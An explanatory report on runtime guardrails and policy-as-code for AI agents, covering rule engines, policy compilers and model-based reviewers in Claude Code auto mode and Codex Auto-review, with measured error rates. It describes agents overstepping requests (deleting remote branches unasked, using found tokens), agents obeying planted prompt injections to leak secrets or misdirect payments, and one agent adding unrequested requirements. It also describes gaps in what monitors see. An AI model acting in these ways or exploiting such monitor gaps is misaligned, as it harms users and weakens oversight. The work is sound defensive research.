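# Runtime guardrails and policy-as-code for AI agents: enforcement modes, false alarms and the burden on operators

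## What guardrails and policy-as-code are

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools, such as a shell, a database or a payment service. The model only produces text. To use a tool, it writes a tool call, which consists of the tool's name and some arguments, and ordinary software around the model reads the call and executes it. An operator can add a check between these two steps, before the call has any effect.

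A runtime guardrail is any check on an agent's inputs, outputs or tool calls while the agent is running. Policy-as-code means writing rules in a formal language, keeping them in versioned files, and having a program evaluate them. The two overlap, because a policy file that a program evaluates before each tool call is also a guardrail.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post on the company's coding agent, describes several cases adapted from an internal incident log. In one, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work in a code repository, and developers keep branches on their own machines and in a remote repository that the team shares. The agent listed the remote branches, built a pattern to match the old ones, and issued a command to delete them, though the user may have meant only the local copies. Anthropic calls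 such behaviour overeager because the agent pursues the user's real goal but goes further than the user would approve.

### The path of a tool call

The deletion takes two tool calls. The user's request enters the agent's context, which is the text the model works from. The model writes a call to list the remote branches, and the surrounding software runs it and adds the list to the context as a tool result. The model then writes a call to delete the matching branches. The software runs it, removing the branches from the shared repository, and returns a confirmation. The agent can then report that the cleanup is done.

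A check can screen what the agent reads. In auto mode, a Claude Code setting that hands approvals to classifiers, a probe scans file contents, web pages and other tool outputs before they enter the agent's context. If a passage looks like a prompt injection, which is an attempt to hijack the agent, the probe adds a warning. It would have had nothing to flag in the branch case, because the request was genuine and the list of branches contained no injected instructions.

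A check can also run on the tool call itself. Anthropic lets users attach scripts, called hooks, that run before and after every tool call. One of Anthropic's sample scripts reads each proposed file-removal command and returns "deny" if it would force-delete a whole directory tree. A similar script could look for commands that delete remote branches. Before the call runs, the whole action is available as structured data and the repository is still intact.

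The last place is the result, after execution. A check there can keep a leaked password out of the context, or alert an operator, but it can't prevent what the call has already done. (The result of one call is also reading matter for the next, so one piece of software often covers both positions, as Anthropic's probe does.)

A tool call can also return no error when the action was wrong. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) studied agents on the airline part of τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service. The airline tools execute any well-formed call, including cancellations that the airline's written policy forbids. With a low-cost model as the agent, 78% of the failures left the database in a wrong state without any tool raising an error. The paper then tested four "gates", small programs that read the proposed call and the current database before a write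 and either allow the call or refuse it with a reason. With the gates, the share of successful trials rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a second set of runs with fresh random seeds showed almost the same gain. A newer model also gained about ten points, but the paper treats that unreplicated run as only suggestive. The gates added little in a retail domain, where the tools already enforce their own conditions. So a check on the call helps most when the tool would otherwise execute whatever it receives, and a command that deletes branches is close to that kind of tool for anyone with the right credentials.

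Many operators start by writing the prohibition into the agent's instructions. That is not a check in the sense used here, because nothing outside the model acts on it. For the same reason, a prose file that says "never delete remote branches" is not a policy file if only the agent reads it. Ariel Assaraf, chief executive of Coralogix, argues in Help Net Security's *Stop watching what AI agents say and start watching what they do* that a system prompt can describe a boundary but cannot enforce it. His company builds enforcement layers, so he has an interest in that conclusion, but Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) reach the same view in an academic paper, *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*. They call prompt-based defences a best-effort heuristic with no formal guarantee that the agent will comply.

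### Decision point and enforcement point

The terms for the parts of a check are older than language models. *A Framework for Policy-based Admission Control* (Yavatkar, Pendarakis and Guerin, 2000) describes how to control which data flows may reserve capacity on a network. It distinguishes the policy decision point, which computes the verdict, from the policy enforcement point, which carries it out. When a request arrives, the enforcement point holds it and sends a query to the decision point, then admits or refuses the request according to the verdict.

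In the branch deletion example, the enforcement point is the software that would run the command. It pauses the call and sends the decision point the tool's name and arguments, perhaps with the user's identity or part of the conversation. The decision point may be a ten-line script, a policy engine on another server, or a second language model, and the enforcement point can work the same way with any of them. Both may also run on the same machine, as Yavatkar and colleagues allowed.

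The distinction matters because the two parts fail differently. A decision point can return the wrong verdict, while an enforcement point can fail to request one, in which case the rules have no effect. Yavatkar and colleagues required the enforcement point to consult the decision point even when a request carried no policy information, because otherwise a request could escape control by omitting it. Palumbo and colleagues set out equivalent conditions for agents, which an operator cannot test by reviewing the policy file alone: the system must intercept every security-relevant action before its external effect, and the facts it supplies to the policy must describe the situation accurately.

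The effect of a verdict also depends on how the policy engine is set. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a gateway for agents that, according to AWS, intercepts all agent traffic passing through it and evaluates each request against the customer's rules before allowing access to a tool. The customer can set the policy engine to enforce its decisions or only to record them, in a mode AWS calls LOG_ONLY. With a rule against remote deletion, the engine would return "deny" for the branch command in both modes, but in LOG_ONLY the command would still run and delete the branches.

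### Two traditions

Policy-as-code comes from access control, which means deciding who may do what to which resource. Programmers used to write these decisions directly into each application. Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024) illustrate the problem in *Cedar* with a made-up to-do-list program. Four nested conditions decide who may read a list, dropping one "not" changes the answer, and an auditor has to read the application's source code to find the rule. Their alternative, "policies as code", moves the rules into a separate language. The application keeps one unchanging call to an engine that applies the rules.

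The architecture of XACML, an access-control standard that dates from February 2003, already had a decision point and an enforcement point, according to TechTarget's *XACML (Extensible Access Control Markup Language)*. Open Policy Agent, a later general-purpose engine, joined the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), a home for open-source infrastructure projects, in April 2018 and graduated from the foundation's incubation stage in February 2021, according to CNCF's *Cloud Native Computing Foundation Announces Open Policy Agent Graduation* (2021). AWS announced the public release of Cedar, a newer language, in *Introducing Cedar, an open-source language for access control* (2023). AWS later made Cedar the rule language of the agent gateway because, the company says, people can read it and machines can analyse it.

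The word "guardrail" has a separate origin, in filters for chatbots. *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024) lists several early ones, including OpenAI's moderation endpoint, which checks text against the company's usage policy, and Llama Guard, a language model trained to answer "safe" or "unsafe". *Building Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2024) points out that nobody can guarantee the reliability of Llama Guard's verdicts, because they depend on the model's own understanding of the categories.

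NeMo Guardrails, one of the best-known early guardrail products, is an Nvidia toolkit that sits between the user and the chatbot. It combines formal rules with model judgement. Developers write rules for the course of a conversation in a small formal language, but for moderation the toolkit uses a language model to judge whether the user's message, and then the chatbot's reply, is acceptable. In *NeMo Guardrails*, Rebedea, Dinu and colleagues (2023) tested their toolkit on equal numbers of harmful and helpful prompts. The two moderation steps together blocked close to 99% of the harmful prompts and 2% of the helpful ones.

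Neither tradition was designed with cases like the branch deletion in mind. Access control checks whether the user may delete remote branches. Many developers may, and the agent acts with their permissions. A content filter checks whether text is harmful, but a deletion command is ordinary text that developers type every week. The problem lies in how the action relates to the request, so a check has to take both into account in some way.

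### Three questions behind one phrase

The contrast between guardrails and policy-as-code conflates three properties of a check: how it reaches a result, when it runs, and what happens when it fires. These properties vary independently, as several real checks show.

| Check | How it reaches the verdict | When it runs | What happens when it fires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Policy Agent's example for server configurations | Rule | When servers are set up, and in periodic audits | Lists the violations |
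| Anthropic's sample hook | Rule | Before the tool call | Blocks |
| Reddy and colleagues' gates | Rule, with access to the database | Before a write | Blocks and gives the agent a reason |
| AWS's gateway | Rule | Before the tool call | Logs or blocks, as the customer chooses |
| Anthropic's auto-mode classifier | Model | Before the tool call | Blocks; after repeated blocks, asks a person or ends the session |
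| Anthropic's check on a returning subagent (a helper agent) | Model | After the helper's work, before the main agent receives it | Warns |

Policy-as-code can run while an agent is working, provided somebody connects it to a runtime enforcement point. Open Policy Agent answers queries from live services, and the AWS gateway evaluates its rules as the agent works. Many engineers first met policy-as-code as a test on configuration files before deployment, which probably explains part of the mistaken belief that code policies belong to the build stage and guardrails to the running system.

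The main remaining difference is whether the verdict comes from a rule or from a model's judgement. A rule engine such as Cedar returns the same decision every time for the same request, data and policies. A model reviewer, meaning a guardrail whose verdict comes from a language model or trained classifier, can take account of wording and circumstances that no rule covers, but it can also misread them. Some systems combine the two. Palumbo and colleagues allow a formal rule to call a classifier as one of its conditions, and auto mode lets a fixed list of harmless tools through before its classifier runs.

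### False alarms and misses

Whatever produces the verdict, it can be wrong in two directions. For the branch deletion the four possible outcomes are these:

| | The user wanted the remote branches gone | The user meant only the local branches |
|---|---|---|
| **The check flags the deletion** | False alarm: the check flags an acceptable action | Correct flag |
| **The check lets it through** | Correct pass | Miss: a harmful action runs |

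A false alarm, or false positive, is an acceptable action that the check flags. A miss, or false negative, is an action that the check should have stopped but let through. Anthropic reports false alarms as the share of benign actions that its classifier blocks, and misses as the share of dangerous actions that it allows. Precision is the share of flagged actions that the check was right to flag.

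Rules, like models, produce false alarms. Reddy and colleagues audited their gates one at a time and found that a single gate accounted for almost all the benefit, with 100% precision over 161 firings. Another had a precision of 5%, so about nineteen of every twenty flags were wrong. Both were short deterministic programs, which always give the same answer for the same call in the same state, even when a badly chosen condition makes that answer wrong.

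The command is identical in both columns of the table above, but the user's intent differs. A rule can detect that the command deletes branches in the shared repository, but a flat ban would stop every developer who wanted the remote cleaned up as well as the incident in the log. Anthropic leaves the question of intent to its classifier, which is instructed to treat a request like "clean up my branches" as too vague to authorise a batch deletion. A rule can partly address this by requiring evidence, as in an example from Palumbo and colleagues that denies a protected call unless the record contains an approval. Somebody still has to read the command and approve it.

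## Writing the rules as code

### Prose files and enforced rules

Coding agents load a prose file of instructions, usually named something like AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, from the root of a repository into the model's context. An instruction in that file works only if the model follows it, whereas a program enforces a policy file whether or not the model has read it.

In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026), an independent researcher, tried to measure how well a prose file works as a control. Dhuri tested a 278-word rules file on four coding agents: Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI, and OpenCode running a DeepSeek model. Each agent worked in small repositories with no file, with the rules file, and with a neutral file of about the same length that contained no checkable rule. Hidden tests scored the resulting code. Three of the agents also faced four temptations: a forbidden route alongside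 a service that refused them, a powerful credential near an expired one, an instruction planted in material they had to read, and a recommendation to install an invented software package. Dhuri switched off the vendors' permission prompts and, for every temptation except the package, planned to compare runs with and without a gate. The gate was a plain filter that used a fixed table of forbidden requests and no model.

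The study did not settle its main question. Dhuri registered nine hypotheses before the run, and four of them predicted that the rules file would reduce crossings, one for each temptation. The analysis gave no verdict on these four because each condition had only 15 runs, short of the preset minimum of 20. An error in the run script also placed all the no-file and rules-file runs at the three network boundaries behind the gate, so they can't show how often an agent would have crossed without it. Three other hypotheses were inconclusive: that the file reduces bugs, that its influence fades over successive steps, and that it lowers test scores by no more than five points. Dhuri never evaluated the eighth, which depended on the bug result. The ninth, about monetary cost, was partially supported. For Claude Code, carrying the rules cost about the same as carrying neutral text of equal length.

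The counts are small. Behind the gate, agents attempted forbidden requests in 3 of 45 runs without the rules file and 2 of 45 with it, and the gate blocked them all. With the neutral file and no gate, the same kinds of request reached the service in 7 of 45 runs. There is one hint that the written rules affected behavior. OpenCode used an access token it had found in the repository in all five runs without a file and in four of five with the neutral file. With the rules file, which for this test included a line against using credentials not given for the task, no found token reached the service. In one of those five runs, however, the agent tried a found token on a destructive route and the gate blocked it.

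The clearest effect was a drop in Codex CLI's pass rate on the hidden tests, from 99.0% without the file to 67.7% with it. The other three agents' pass rates changed by less than 2.5 points. One line of the file required an idempotency key (an identifier that stops a repeated request from taking effect twice) on any operation that a caller might retry. Another required agents to implement exactly what the task asked. Codex CLI required the key on routes the task had not mentioned, and hidden tests failed because they never sent one. Dhuri concedes that Codex CLI's reading is defensible, since the file also instructed agents to choose the strictest reading in doubtful cases, and that the tests encode Dhuri's own reading. The interpretation of the file therefore depended on the agent, whereas a rule engine applies the same interpretation, possibly a bad one, to every agent.

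Palumbo and colleagues compared a prompt with an enforced rule more directly, also on a small scale. Their agent, built on GPT-4.1-mini, had to summarise a document containing a planted instruction to send secret files to an outside address. When a prompt forbade this, the agent sent the files in all five trials. Under each of three enforced configurations, it never sent them, and it still completed the harmless version of the task every time. They tested only one attack on one fairly weak model, and they built the test for their own system.

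The prose file is still useful, because an agent that has never seen a rule can only learn of it by having an action refused. In the airline experiments of Reddy and colleagues and of Palumbo and colleagues, the agents had the written policy in their context whether or not a program enforced it.

### What a rule can refer to

Rule languages differ mainly in how much of the situation a rule can mention. The plainest kind is an allowlist, which permits the commands on it and refuses everything else:

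```
allow: git status, git log, git fetch
```

Anyone can read and review such a list, but it treats every use of a command the same way. In Git, developers publish their work with `git push`, and a variant of the same command deletes a remote branch. Listing `git push` therefore allows the deletion too, while omitting it stops the agent from publishing anything.

Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, measured this bluntness. The team, most of them at Google, assumed that an attacker had taken full control of the agent and checked whether the policy still permitted any sequence of calls that achieved the attacker's goal. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of short office tasks with planted attacks, a tool allowlist written for each task ruled out between 82.7% and 86.8% of attacks, depending on the model that wrote it. Many of those attacks needed a tool that the task did not require.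 On Toolathlon, a benchmark of longer tasks, the team designed attacks around the tools each task already required, and the allowlist ruled out only 32.4%.

The next step is a condition on the arguments of a call. In Cedar, the language of the AWS gateway, a rule against remote deletion could look like this:

```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"git_push", resource)
when { context.flags.contains("--delete") };
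```

If a separate rule permits pushing, the agent can still publish but cannot delete. Rego, the language of Open Policy Agent, can express the same condition. Both versions rely on other software to parse the command line into fields such as `flags`, and a shell offers many ways to write the same action. Tiffany and colleagues argue more generally that conditions on arguments suit a narrow tool such as `send_money(recipient, amount)`, but that judging a tool that runs arbitrary code would require program analysis. It is therefore worth giving the agent a dedicated tool, such as `delete_remote_branch(name)`, and blocking deletion through the shell. The remaining examples assume that an operator has done this.

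AgentSpec, a rule language published by Wang, Poskitt and Sun in 2025, divides a rule into a trigger, a predicate and an enforcement action. A rule of that shape might read:

```
trigger   delete_remote_branch
check     has_unmerged_commits
enforce   ask_user
```

The trigger names the event. The predicate is ordinary code, which here checks the repository for work not yet merged into the main branch. The last line names the response, so the rule's author can choose something other than a refusal. A Cedar decision, by contrast, is either "allow" or "deny", and the software around the engine has to supply any other response.

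So far each rule has judged a call by itself. Sapien, the engine that Tiffany and colleagues built, can also refer to the order of calls and carry values from one call to the next. In its notation the branch case could be:

```
list_branches@seen . delete_remote_branch(name=PREDICATE(merged_in_seen))*
```

The dot means "then", `@seen` stores the result of the listing, and the star permits any number of repetitions. `merged_in_seen` is a short Python function that looks up the proposed name in the stored list. Until the agent lists the branches, the engine refuses every deletion. After that, it permits deleting only branches that the listing showed as merged. It also refuses any tool that the expression doesn't mention. The engine compiles the expression into states that mark progress through it, keeps the stored values beside each state, and refuses any call that no current state allows.

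For each task, a language model writes a Sapien policy from the user's request and the tool documentation, before the agent reads anything an attacker could have written. On the same tests as the allowlists, these policies ruled out 93.2% to 95.2% of attacks on AgentDojo and 64.6% on Toolathlon. The agents completed one to five fewer of AgentDojo's 97 tasks than they did without a policy. Some of those losses came from wrong guesses about data. For example, one policy expected "London Luxury Hotel" where the database had "London Luxury".

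FORGE, the system by Palumbo and colleagues, can refer to where data came from. Its rules are in Datalog, a logic language that database researchers developed for queries, in which `:-` means "if":

```
Tainted(e) :- UntrustedInput(e).
Tainted(e) :- DependsOn(e, d), Tainted(d).
Deny(a)    :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).
```

An event counts as tainted if it is untrusted input or depends on another tainted event. Because the second line refers to itself, taint travels along a chain of any length, such as from a web page to a summary to an email. The last line denies an outgoing message that is both tainted and carries a secret. To apply these rules, FORGE keeps a graph of every message, tool call and tool result, linking each event to whatever went into it. It cautiously assumes that a model's output depends on everything in the history it received, which can stop agents from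 completing legitimate tasks. On AgentDojo, adding such a policy to a prompt-based defence cut successful attacks from 14.1% to 0.9%, but the share of tasks that agents completed without an attack fell from 83.7% to 62.5%.

### The branch rule and what else it stops

The branch incident from Anthropic's log also turns on where something came from. The user never named the branches; the agent worked out the names from a listing. In FORGE's style, a rule could require the user to have named each one:

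```
NamedByUser(b) :- Branch(b), UserMessage(m), mentions(m, b).

Deny(a) :- Actions(a), is_tool(a, "delete_remote_branch"),
           b = tool_arg(a, "name"), not NamedByUser(b).
```

This would have stopped the deletion in the log. It would also stop several harmless ones, and let at least one harmful one through:

| The user's request | What the agent tries to delete | Verdict | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
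| "Clean up old branches", meaning the local copies | Remote branches that match a pattern | Deny | Correct block |
| "Clean up old branches", meaning the shared repository too | The same branches | Deny | False alarm |
| "Delete everything I merged last month" | The merged branches | Deny | False alarm |
| "Delete the branches listed in stale.txt" | The branches in the file | Deny | False alarm |
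| A request that doesn't mention branches | A temporary branch that the agent itself pushed ten minutes ago | Deny | False alarm |
| "Delete login-fix", meaning the local copy | The remote branch login-fix | No denial | Miss |

In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) measured how much this kind of rule can interfere with harmless tasks. They compared two rule sets on AgentDojo's tasks for a workplace chat service. The sets differed in only one rule. In the first set, that rule checked for an argument that the tools didn't have, so it never fired. In the second, a repaired version refused any action whose target the user had not named. The repair cut successful attacks from 15 of 105 to none, but it also cut the share of harmless tasks completed from 57.1% to 14.3%. Ordinary chat work involves many targets that the agent discovers by reading, like the branch names in `stale.txt`.

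An operator can write exceptions, such as for merged branches or branches that the agent created in the same session. Each exception needs another fact, and somebody has to make sure the engine receives it. The form of the rule also determines what happens when a fact is missing. If the software fails to record a message from the user, the branch rule blocks the action, because it denies whatever it can't find a name for. But if nobody has labelled an untrusted document as untrusted, the taint rule lets the email go out.

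### Compiling a written policy

Many organisations already have a policy in prose, which a language model can translate into rules. Palumbo and colleagues offer such a translator for FORGE but do not guarantee its accuracy. The model may omit a clause, misstate a condition, or add a rule that the text does not support. They therefore check that each requirement has a corresponding rule and that every rule is based on the policy.

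Yu and colleagues, who work at the company Corners, looked closely at how translation fails. Their compiler, NOMOS, works in four passes:

1. A program splits the policy into clauses.
2. A language model turns each clause into candidate rules, choosing conditions from a fixed vocabulary. The compiler repeats this five times and later keeps the candidates that win a majority.
3. A program tests each candidate against the list of tools and their arguments, and repairs or rejects the defective ones.
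4. A program writes out the surviving rules, each with the sentence it came from.

At run time, the gate uses only facts from tool results and the user's own messages, never the agent's claims. An agent that has picked up the false statement "the user has approved this transfer" can't satisfy a rule by repeating it.

The third pass was essential. In the retail policy of τ²-bench, the customer-service benchmark, one clause tells the agent to authenticate the user at the start of the conversation. The model turned it into a rule that blocked every tool until the user was authenticated, including the two lookup tools that perform authentication, so no conversation could have proceeded. Another candidate required the user's confirmation before eight read-only tools, so even checking a flight's status would have needed approval. Others depended on arguments that the tool doesn't take, or on an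 authentication step in a domain with no tool for it. In all, 29 of 79 airline candidates and 7 of 53 retail candidates had defects of this kind. When Yu and colleagues switched the checks off, on a separate set of candidates, the compiler produced 14 airline rules and 5 retail rules, of which 8 and 3 respectively could never work.

These checks are easy to run because they need only the rule, the tool descriptions and two small tables, but they can't detect whether a rule matches the meaning of its clause. For example, a telecom policy required the agent to check that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request. The compiler produced a rule that banned payment requests for overdue bills, the only bills for which they should be sent. The inverted rule passed every structural check. Yu and colleagues caught it by replaying the rules over successful recorded conversations, where it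 would have blocked 47 of 49 payment requests.

A subtler error remained. The airline policy says "Basic economy flights cannot be modified", and the compiler attached the ban to the tool that updates flights. But that tool also changes the cabin class, which the policy permits for these tickets, so the gate would have refused legitimate upgrades. A sample contained four such refusals. The hand-written reference rules contained the same mistake. When they were used to judge 228 refusals by the compiled rules, the two sets agreed on every one.

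Clauses can also go missing. The compiler found candidate rules in only 6 of the 8 sections of the airline policy and 8 of the 12 in the retail policy. Yu and colleagues cite a comparable result for AgentSpec, where a language model wrote rules for embodied agents such as robots. Those rules reached 95.56% precision but only 70.96% recall, the share of relevant cases that they caught.

### Compliance and task success

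On the airline tasks of τ²-bench, a guardrail that blocked forbidden actions increased the number of tasks completed. The reason is specific to the benchmark. A forbidden cancellation leaves the database in the wrong state, which the benchmark scores as a failed task, so blocking the cancellation gives the agent a chance to recover.

Reddy and colleagues wrote four gates. One checks whether a reservation is eligible for cancellation, another whether a baggage change respects the allowance, another whether a call alters the number of passengers, and the last whether the agent has read a record before writing to it. If a gate crashes, the call goes ahead. The researchers ran 50 tasks five times each with the gates and five times without, using GPT-4o mini as the agent.

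The overall rise in success rate from 29.6% to 42.0% came mostly from the 26 tasks on which some gate fired, where success rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. On the other 24 tasks, the change was small enough to be chance. Consistency improved more than the average success rate, with the share of tasks on which the agent succeeded in all five attempts rising from 8% without gates to 26% with them. In one task, the user gives false information to obtain a cancellation that the policy forbids. Across several models and settings, gated agents handled this task correctly in all 16 runs, and ungated agents in at most one of 16. The gate used the booking record in the database, so the user's false information did not affect its result.

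The gates did not always help. On another task, the agent kept running into the same refusal and failed all five times. Almost all of the benefit came from the cancellation gate. Removing any of the other four candidate gates slightly raised task success, even the passenger-count gate, which never blocked a correct call, although differences this small could be noise. The gates were also written from the same policy and tested on the same tasks. Part of the gain may come from the refusal message, which tells the agent what was wrong.

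Reddy and colleagues reported task success but did not measure compliance separately. Yu and colleagues measured compliance by running an independent set of hand-written rules over the transcripts. With the gate, violations on the airline tasks fell from 66.3% to 2.6% of the calls that change data, and task success rose from 39.2% to 47.6%. The gain in task success could be chance for single attempts, but it held up when they required success on two, three or four attempts in a row. The gated agent broke fewer rules partly because it made fewer changes, 116 against 353, yet it finished more tasks. The ungated violation rate is 36.8% if the policy is read as letting a single "yes" from the user cover a batch of changes.

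In retail, where the tools enforce more of their own conditions, the same gate cut violations from 30.8% to 6.9% but barely changed task success. Palumbo and colleagues found a similar pattern with three stronger models and rules translated from the same policies. Average success rose from 74.7% to 81.5% in the airline domain, but only from 86.3% to 87.4% in retail. The gain in task success is therefore probably limited to settings where tools accept forbidden calls and a forbidden call ruins the task. Where tasks can succeed despite a violation, blocking the violation may well lower the success rate.

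### Consistent errors and missing facts

A rule engine makes the same mistake every time it is given the same case. *ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) tested logical rules for deciding which tools to admit, using eight ordinary agent tools and a malicious variant of each with the same outward description. Given each tool's description, system calls and observed effects, the rules rejected six of the eight malicious tools and none of the harmless ones. Adding an analysis of the source code raised the number of malicious tools rejected to seven, but the rules then also rejected two harmless tools. One was an administrative tool whose code could run other programs and capture the screen, as administrative tools often can. A language model given the same facts and policy made the same number of errors of each kind, which suggests that the errors came from the facts and the policy more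 than from the engine.

A separate set of rules, which decides whether to allow a particular call during a task, classified all 20 test scenarios correctly. Ravindran and Deochake acknowledge that they designed the scenarios together with the rules, so the perfect score confirms that the program does what they intended but is weak evidence of how it would handle calls they hadn't thought of.

The policy cannot detect some other violations because the engine never receives the fact that makes the action wrong. In the last row of the branch table, the user named `login-fix` and meant the local copy, but no field in the tool call records that. Nor does any field record whether a colleague still needs a branch that the repository lists as merged and idle.

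Yu and colleagues ran into this problem with payments. Their banking rule permits transfers only to recipients whom the user has named or has paid before, and it stopped every attempt to pay the attacker's account. But in 8 of 288 attack trials, the agent responded to the planted instruction by sending money to somebody already in the user's payment history, which the rule allowed. A better rule would have to match each payment to a request for that payment, and the engine had no such record. The rule also blocked payment of a legitimate bill because the account number appeared only in the bill.

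On both benchmarks, more than 80% of the attacks that Tiffany and colleagues' policies failed to rule out depended on the meaning of what the agent wrote, such as whether a summary was faithful or a message said what the user wanted. Sapien can ask a language model narrow yes-or-no questions of this sort. In their security analysis, Tiffany and colleagues assumed that an attacker could always fool that model, so they did not count these checks as protection.

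### Speed and upkeep

Evaluating a rule takes almost no time. NOMOS averaged 3 microseconds per decision over 1,801 replayed calls. Palumbo and colleagues measured a median below one millisecond for FORGE on the customer-service tasks, and Sapien's deterministic checks also took less than a millisecond per step.

The delays come from writing the policy and from refusals. Sapien spent an average of 148 seconds per Toolathlon task writing the policy, and the average task took 679 seconds instead of 548. Each refusal also makes the agent think again, which added 7 to 11 seconds on Toolathlon. FORGE lengthened the median customer-service task by less than 7%, but in the small test with the secret files, runs took 35% to 104% longer. Operators who want to know how much enforcement will slow their agents should therefore time whole tasks and count refusals.

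Writing and maintaining the rules also takes human work. Reddy and colleagues used gates written by hand, and they recommend auditing every gate again for each policy and each model, because the same gates made three tasks worse on a newer model. With NOMOS, a person instead has to define the vocabulary of conditions for each domain (34 conditions across the three customer-service domains), along with code to evaluate each condition and tables showing which tools can satisfy it and which arguments it reads. Compiling the airline policy then took 40 calls to a language model, and each new version of the policy has to be compiled again. With FORGE, somebody must label the untrusted sources and make sure the software records every relevant event.

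This upkeep needs two kinds of knowledge that one person rarely has. The policy owner knows that a basic-economy passenger is allowed to change cabin, while the engineer who maintains the tools knows that one tool handles both cabin changes and flight changes. The faulty airline rule looks correct to anyone who knows only one of these facts, and a later change to the tool could create the same fault in a rule that nobody has edited.

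## Letting a model judge the action

A language model can read a request such as "clean up old branches" alongside the command and judge what the user meant, which a rule can't do. Anthropic's auto mode in Claude Code and OpenAI's Auto-review in Codex both use a model this way to answer permission prompts that the user used to answer. The two systems review different actions and give the model different information.

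### Which calls auto mode reviews

Auto mode sorts each proposed tool call before any model judges it. Tools that can't change anything, such as file reads and text search, run immediately. Edits to files inside the project directory also run immediately, because Anthropic did not want routine coding to wait for a classifier and developers can review those edits later through version control. The classifier judges all other calls: shell commands, web requests, external tools, changes to files outside the project, and subagent launches.

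The user's own permission rules still apply first, and a broad rule could easily let a harmful action bypass the classifier. For convenience, many users had written rules that permit any Python command, which can do almost anything. Auto mode suspends such broad rules. It keeps narrow ones, such as permission to run a test suite, although Anthropic warns that even these can let a destructive argument through unreviewed. A setting can send nearly every shell command to the classifier instead, but each one then has to wait for a verdict.

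The classifier works in two steps. A fast filter, instructed to err on the side of blocking, reads the transcript and the proposed call and outputs a single yes-or-no token. If the call passes the filter, it runs. Otherwise, the model receives the same prompt with a different final instruction, to reason carefully before deciding. Because only the ending has changed, the system can reuse most of the computation from the first step. Most calls pass the filter, so only a few need the second step, which is slower and uses more compute.

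Most of the prompt is fixed text. It instructs the classifier to judge a command by what it would really do, whatever it looks like. A chain of commands counts as one action, and if the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier has to judge the script. The operator can fill in three slots, in ordinary prose, to specify what to trust, what to block, and which exceptions to allow. By default the classifier trusts little beyond the repository the user is working in, so it treats a company's own servers as external unless the company has named them.

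### What the reviewer sees

The auto-mode classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's prose because an agent can write persuasive justifications, such as a claim that the user implicitly approved the action earlier. It also removes tool results, so that a prompt injection in them can't directly hijack the classifier.

Anthropic also tried adding the agent's prose and the tool results, but this made the classifier worse on the company's test set of overeager actions, perhaps because a longer transcript is harder to read and gives the agent's framing more influence. The classifier had the fewest misses when it saw only the tool calls, without the user's messages, but it then blocked things the user had plainly asked for.

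With the stripped view, the classifier can't check where a value came from. If the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never named that job, the classifier can't distinguish a name the agent found in a query result from one it made up. Similarly, in the branch deletion case, the classifier gets the request and the delete command but not the listing the agent worked from, so it can't check which branches have been merged or who created them.

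Anthropic has since filled some of these gaps. According to Anthropic's current documentation, Claude Code itself runs a status check before a command that would discard uncommitted work, and passes the classifier a note on whether any exists. The classifier now also reads the project's CLAUDE.md file, so an instruction there never to force-push (overwrite a branch's shared history) reaches both the agent and the classifier, which is outside the agent.

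The classifier also applies restrictions that the user states in conversation. If the user types "don't push", it should block pushes until the user lifts the restriction. But it rereads the restriction from the transcript each time it checks an action, and compressing the transcript during a long session can remove that message. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for anything that needs a hard guarantee.

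When a classifier checks a subagent's actions, the main agent's instructions appear where a user's message would be, so any task the main agent delegated would look authorised. Auto mode therefore reviews the task when the main agent hands it over, while the user's real request is still available.

### Reviewing only the way out of the sandbox

Auto-review starts from a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files and network addresses the agent can reach. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) compares the source code of eleven coding agents and gives Codex as its example of the most extensive safety controls, with policy rules, a model reviewer and an operating-system sandbox. Most actions never reach the model reviewer.

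By default, Codex runs in a sandbox where it can read files, edit files in an assigned directory and run local commands, all without network access. When an action requires more than that, Codex asks to run it outside the sandbox. Under Auto-review, a separate agent approves or denies the request and gives a reason. This agent does not review actions the sandbox already allows.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's system and gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions from internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and denied seven. The reviewer was GPT-5.4 Thinking, set to low reasoning. In OpenAI's tests, more powerful models were better at recognising risk and working out what the user intended.

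This reviewer receives much more information than Anthropic's. According to OpenAI's documentation page, *Auto-review*, it typically receives the user's messages, the updates the agent showed the user, and the relevant tool calls with their outputs, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can also run its own read-only checks, though it rarely does.

Deleting a remote branch needs the network, so by default the deletion would go to the reviewer unless the user had written a rule exempting it. The reviewer's input would probably include the branch listing, so it might notice a colleague's name in one of the branches. But the input can also include hostile text from tool results. In OpenAI's red-teaming, people and automated systems deliberately attacked the reviewer and found cases where they could mislead it into approving commands. Trębacz and colleagues don't report testing the reviewer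 without the tool outputs or the agent's updates, so we can't tell from their results whether withholding them, as Anthropic does, would have suited this reviewer better.

### The published error rates

Anthropic published these figures in March 2026, when the classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6:

| Test set | What it measures | Fast filter alone | Both steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees | False alarms | 8.5% | 0.4% |
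| 52 real overeager actions | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The reasoning step only examines calls the filter has flagged. It can withdraw flags but can't add them, so it can only reduce false alarms and increase misses. Its value depends on how selectively it withdraws flags. The percentages in the table imply that it cleared about 95% of the harmless calls the filter had flagged and about 11% of the dangerous ones. That is a good trade for anyone who would otherwise face the filter's 8.5% false-alarm rate, but it more than doubled the misses.

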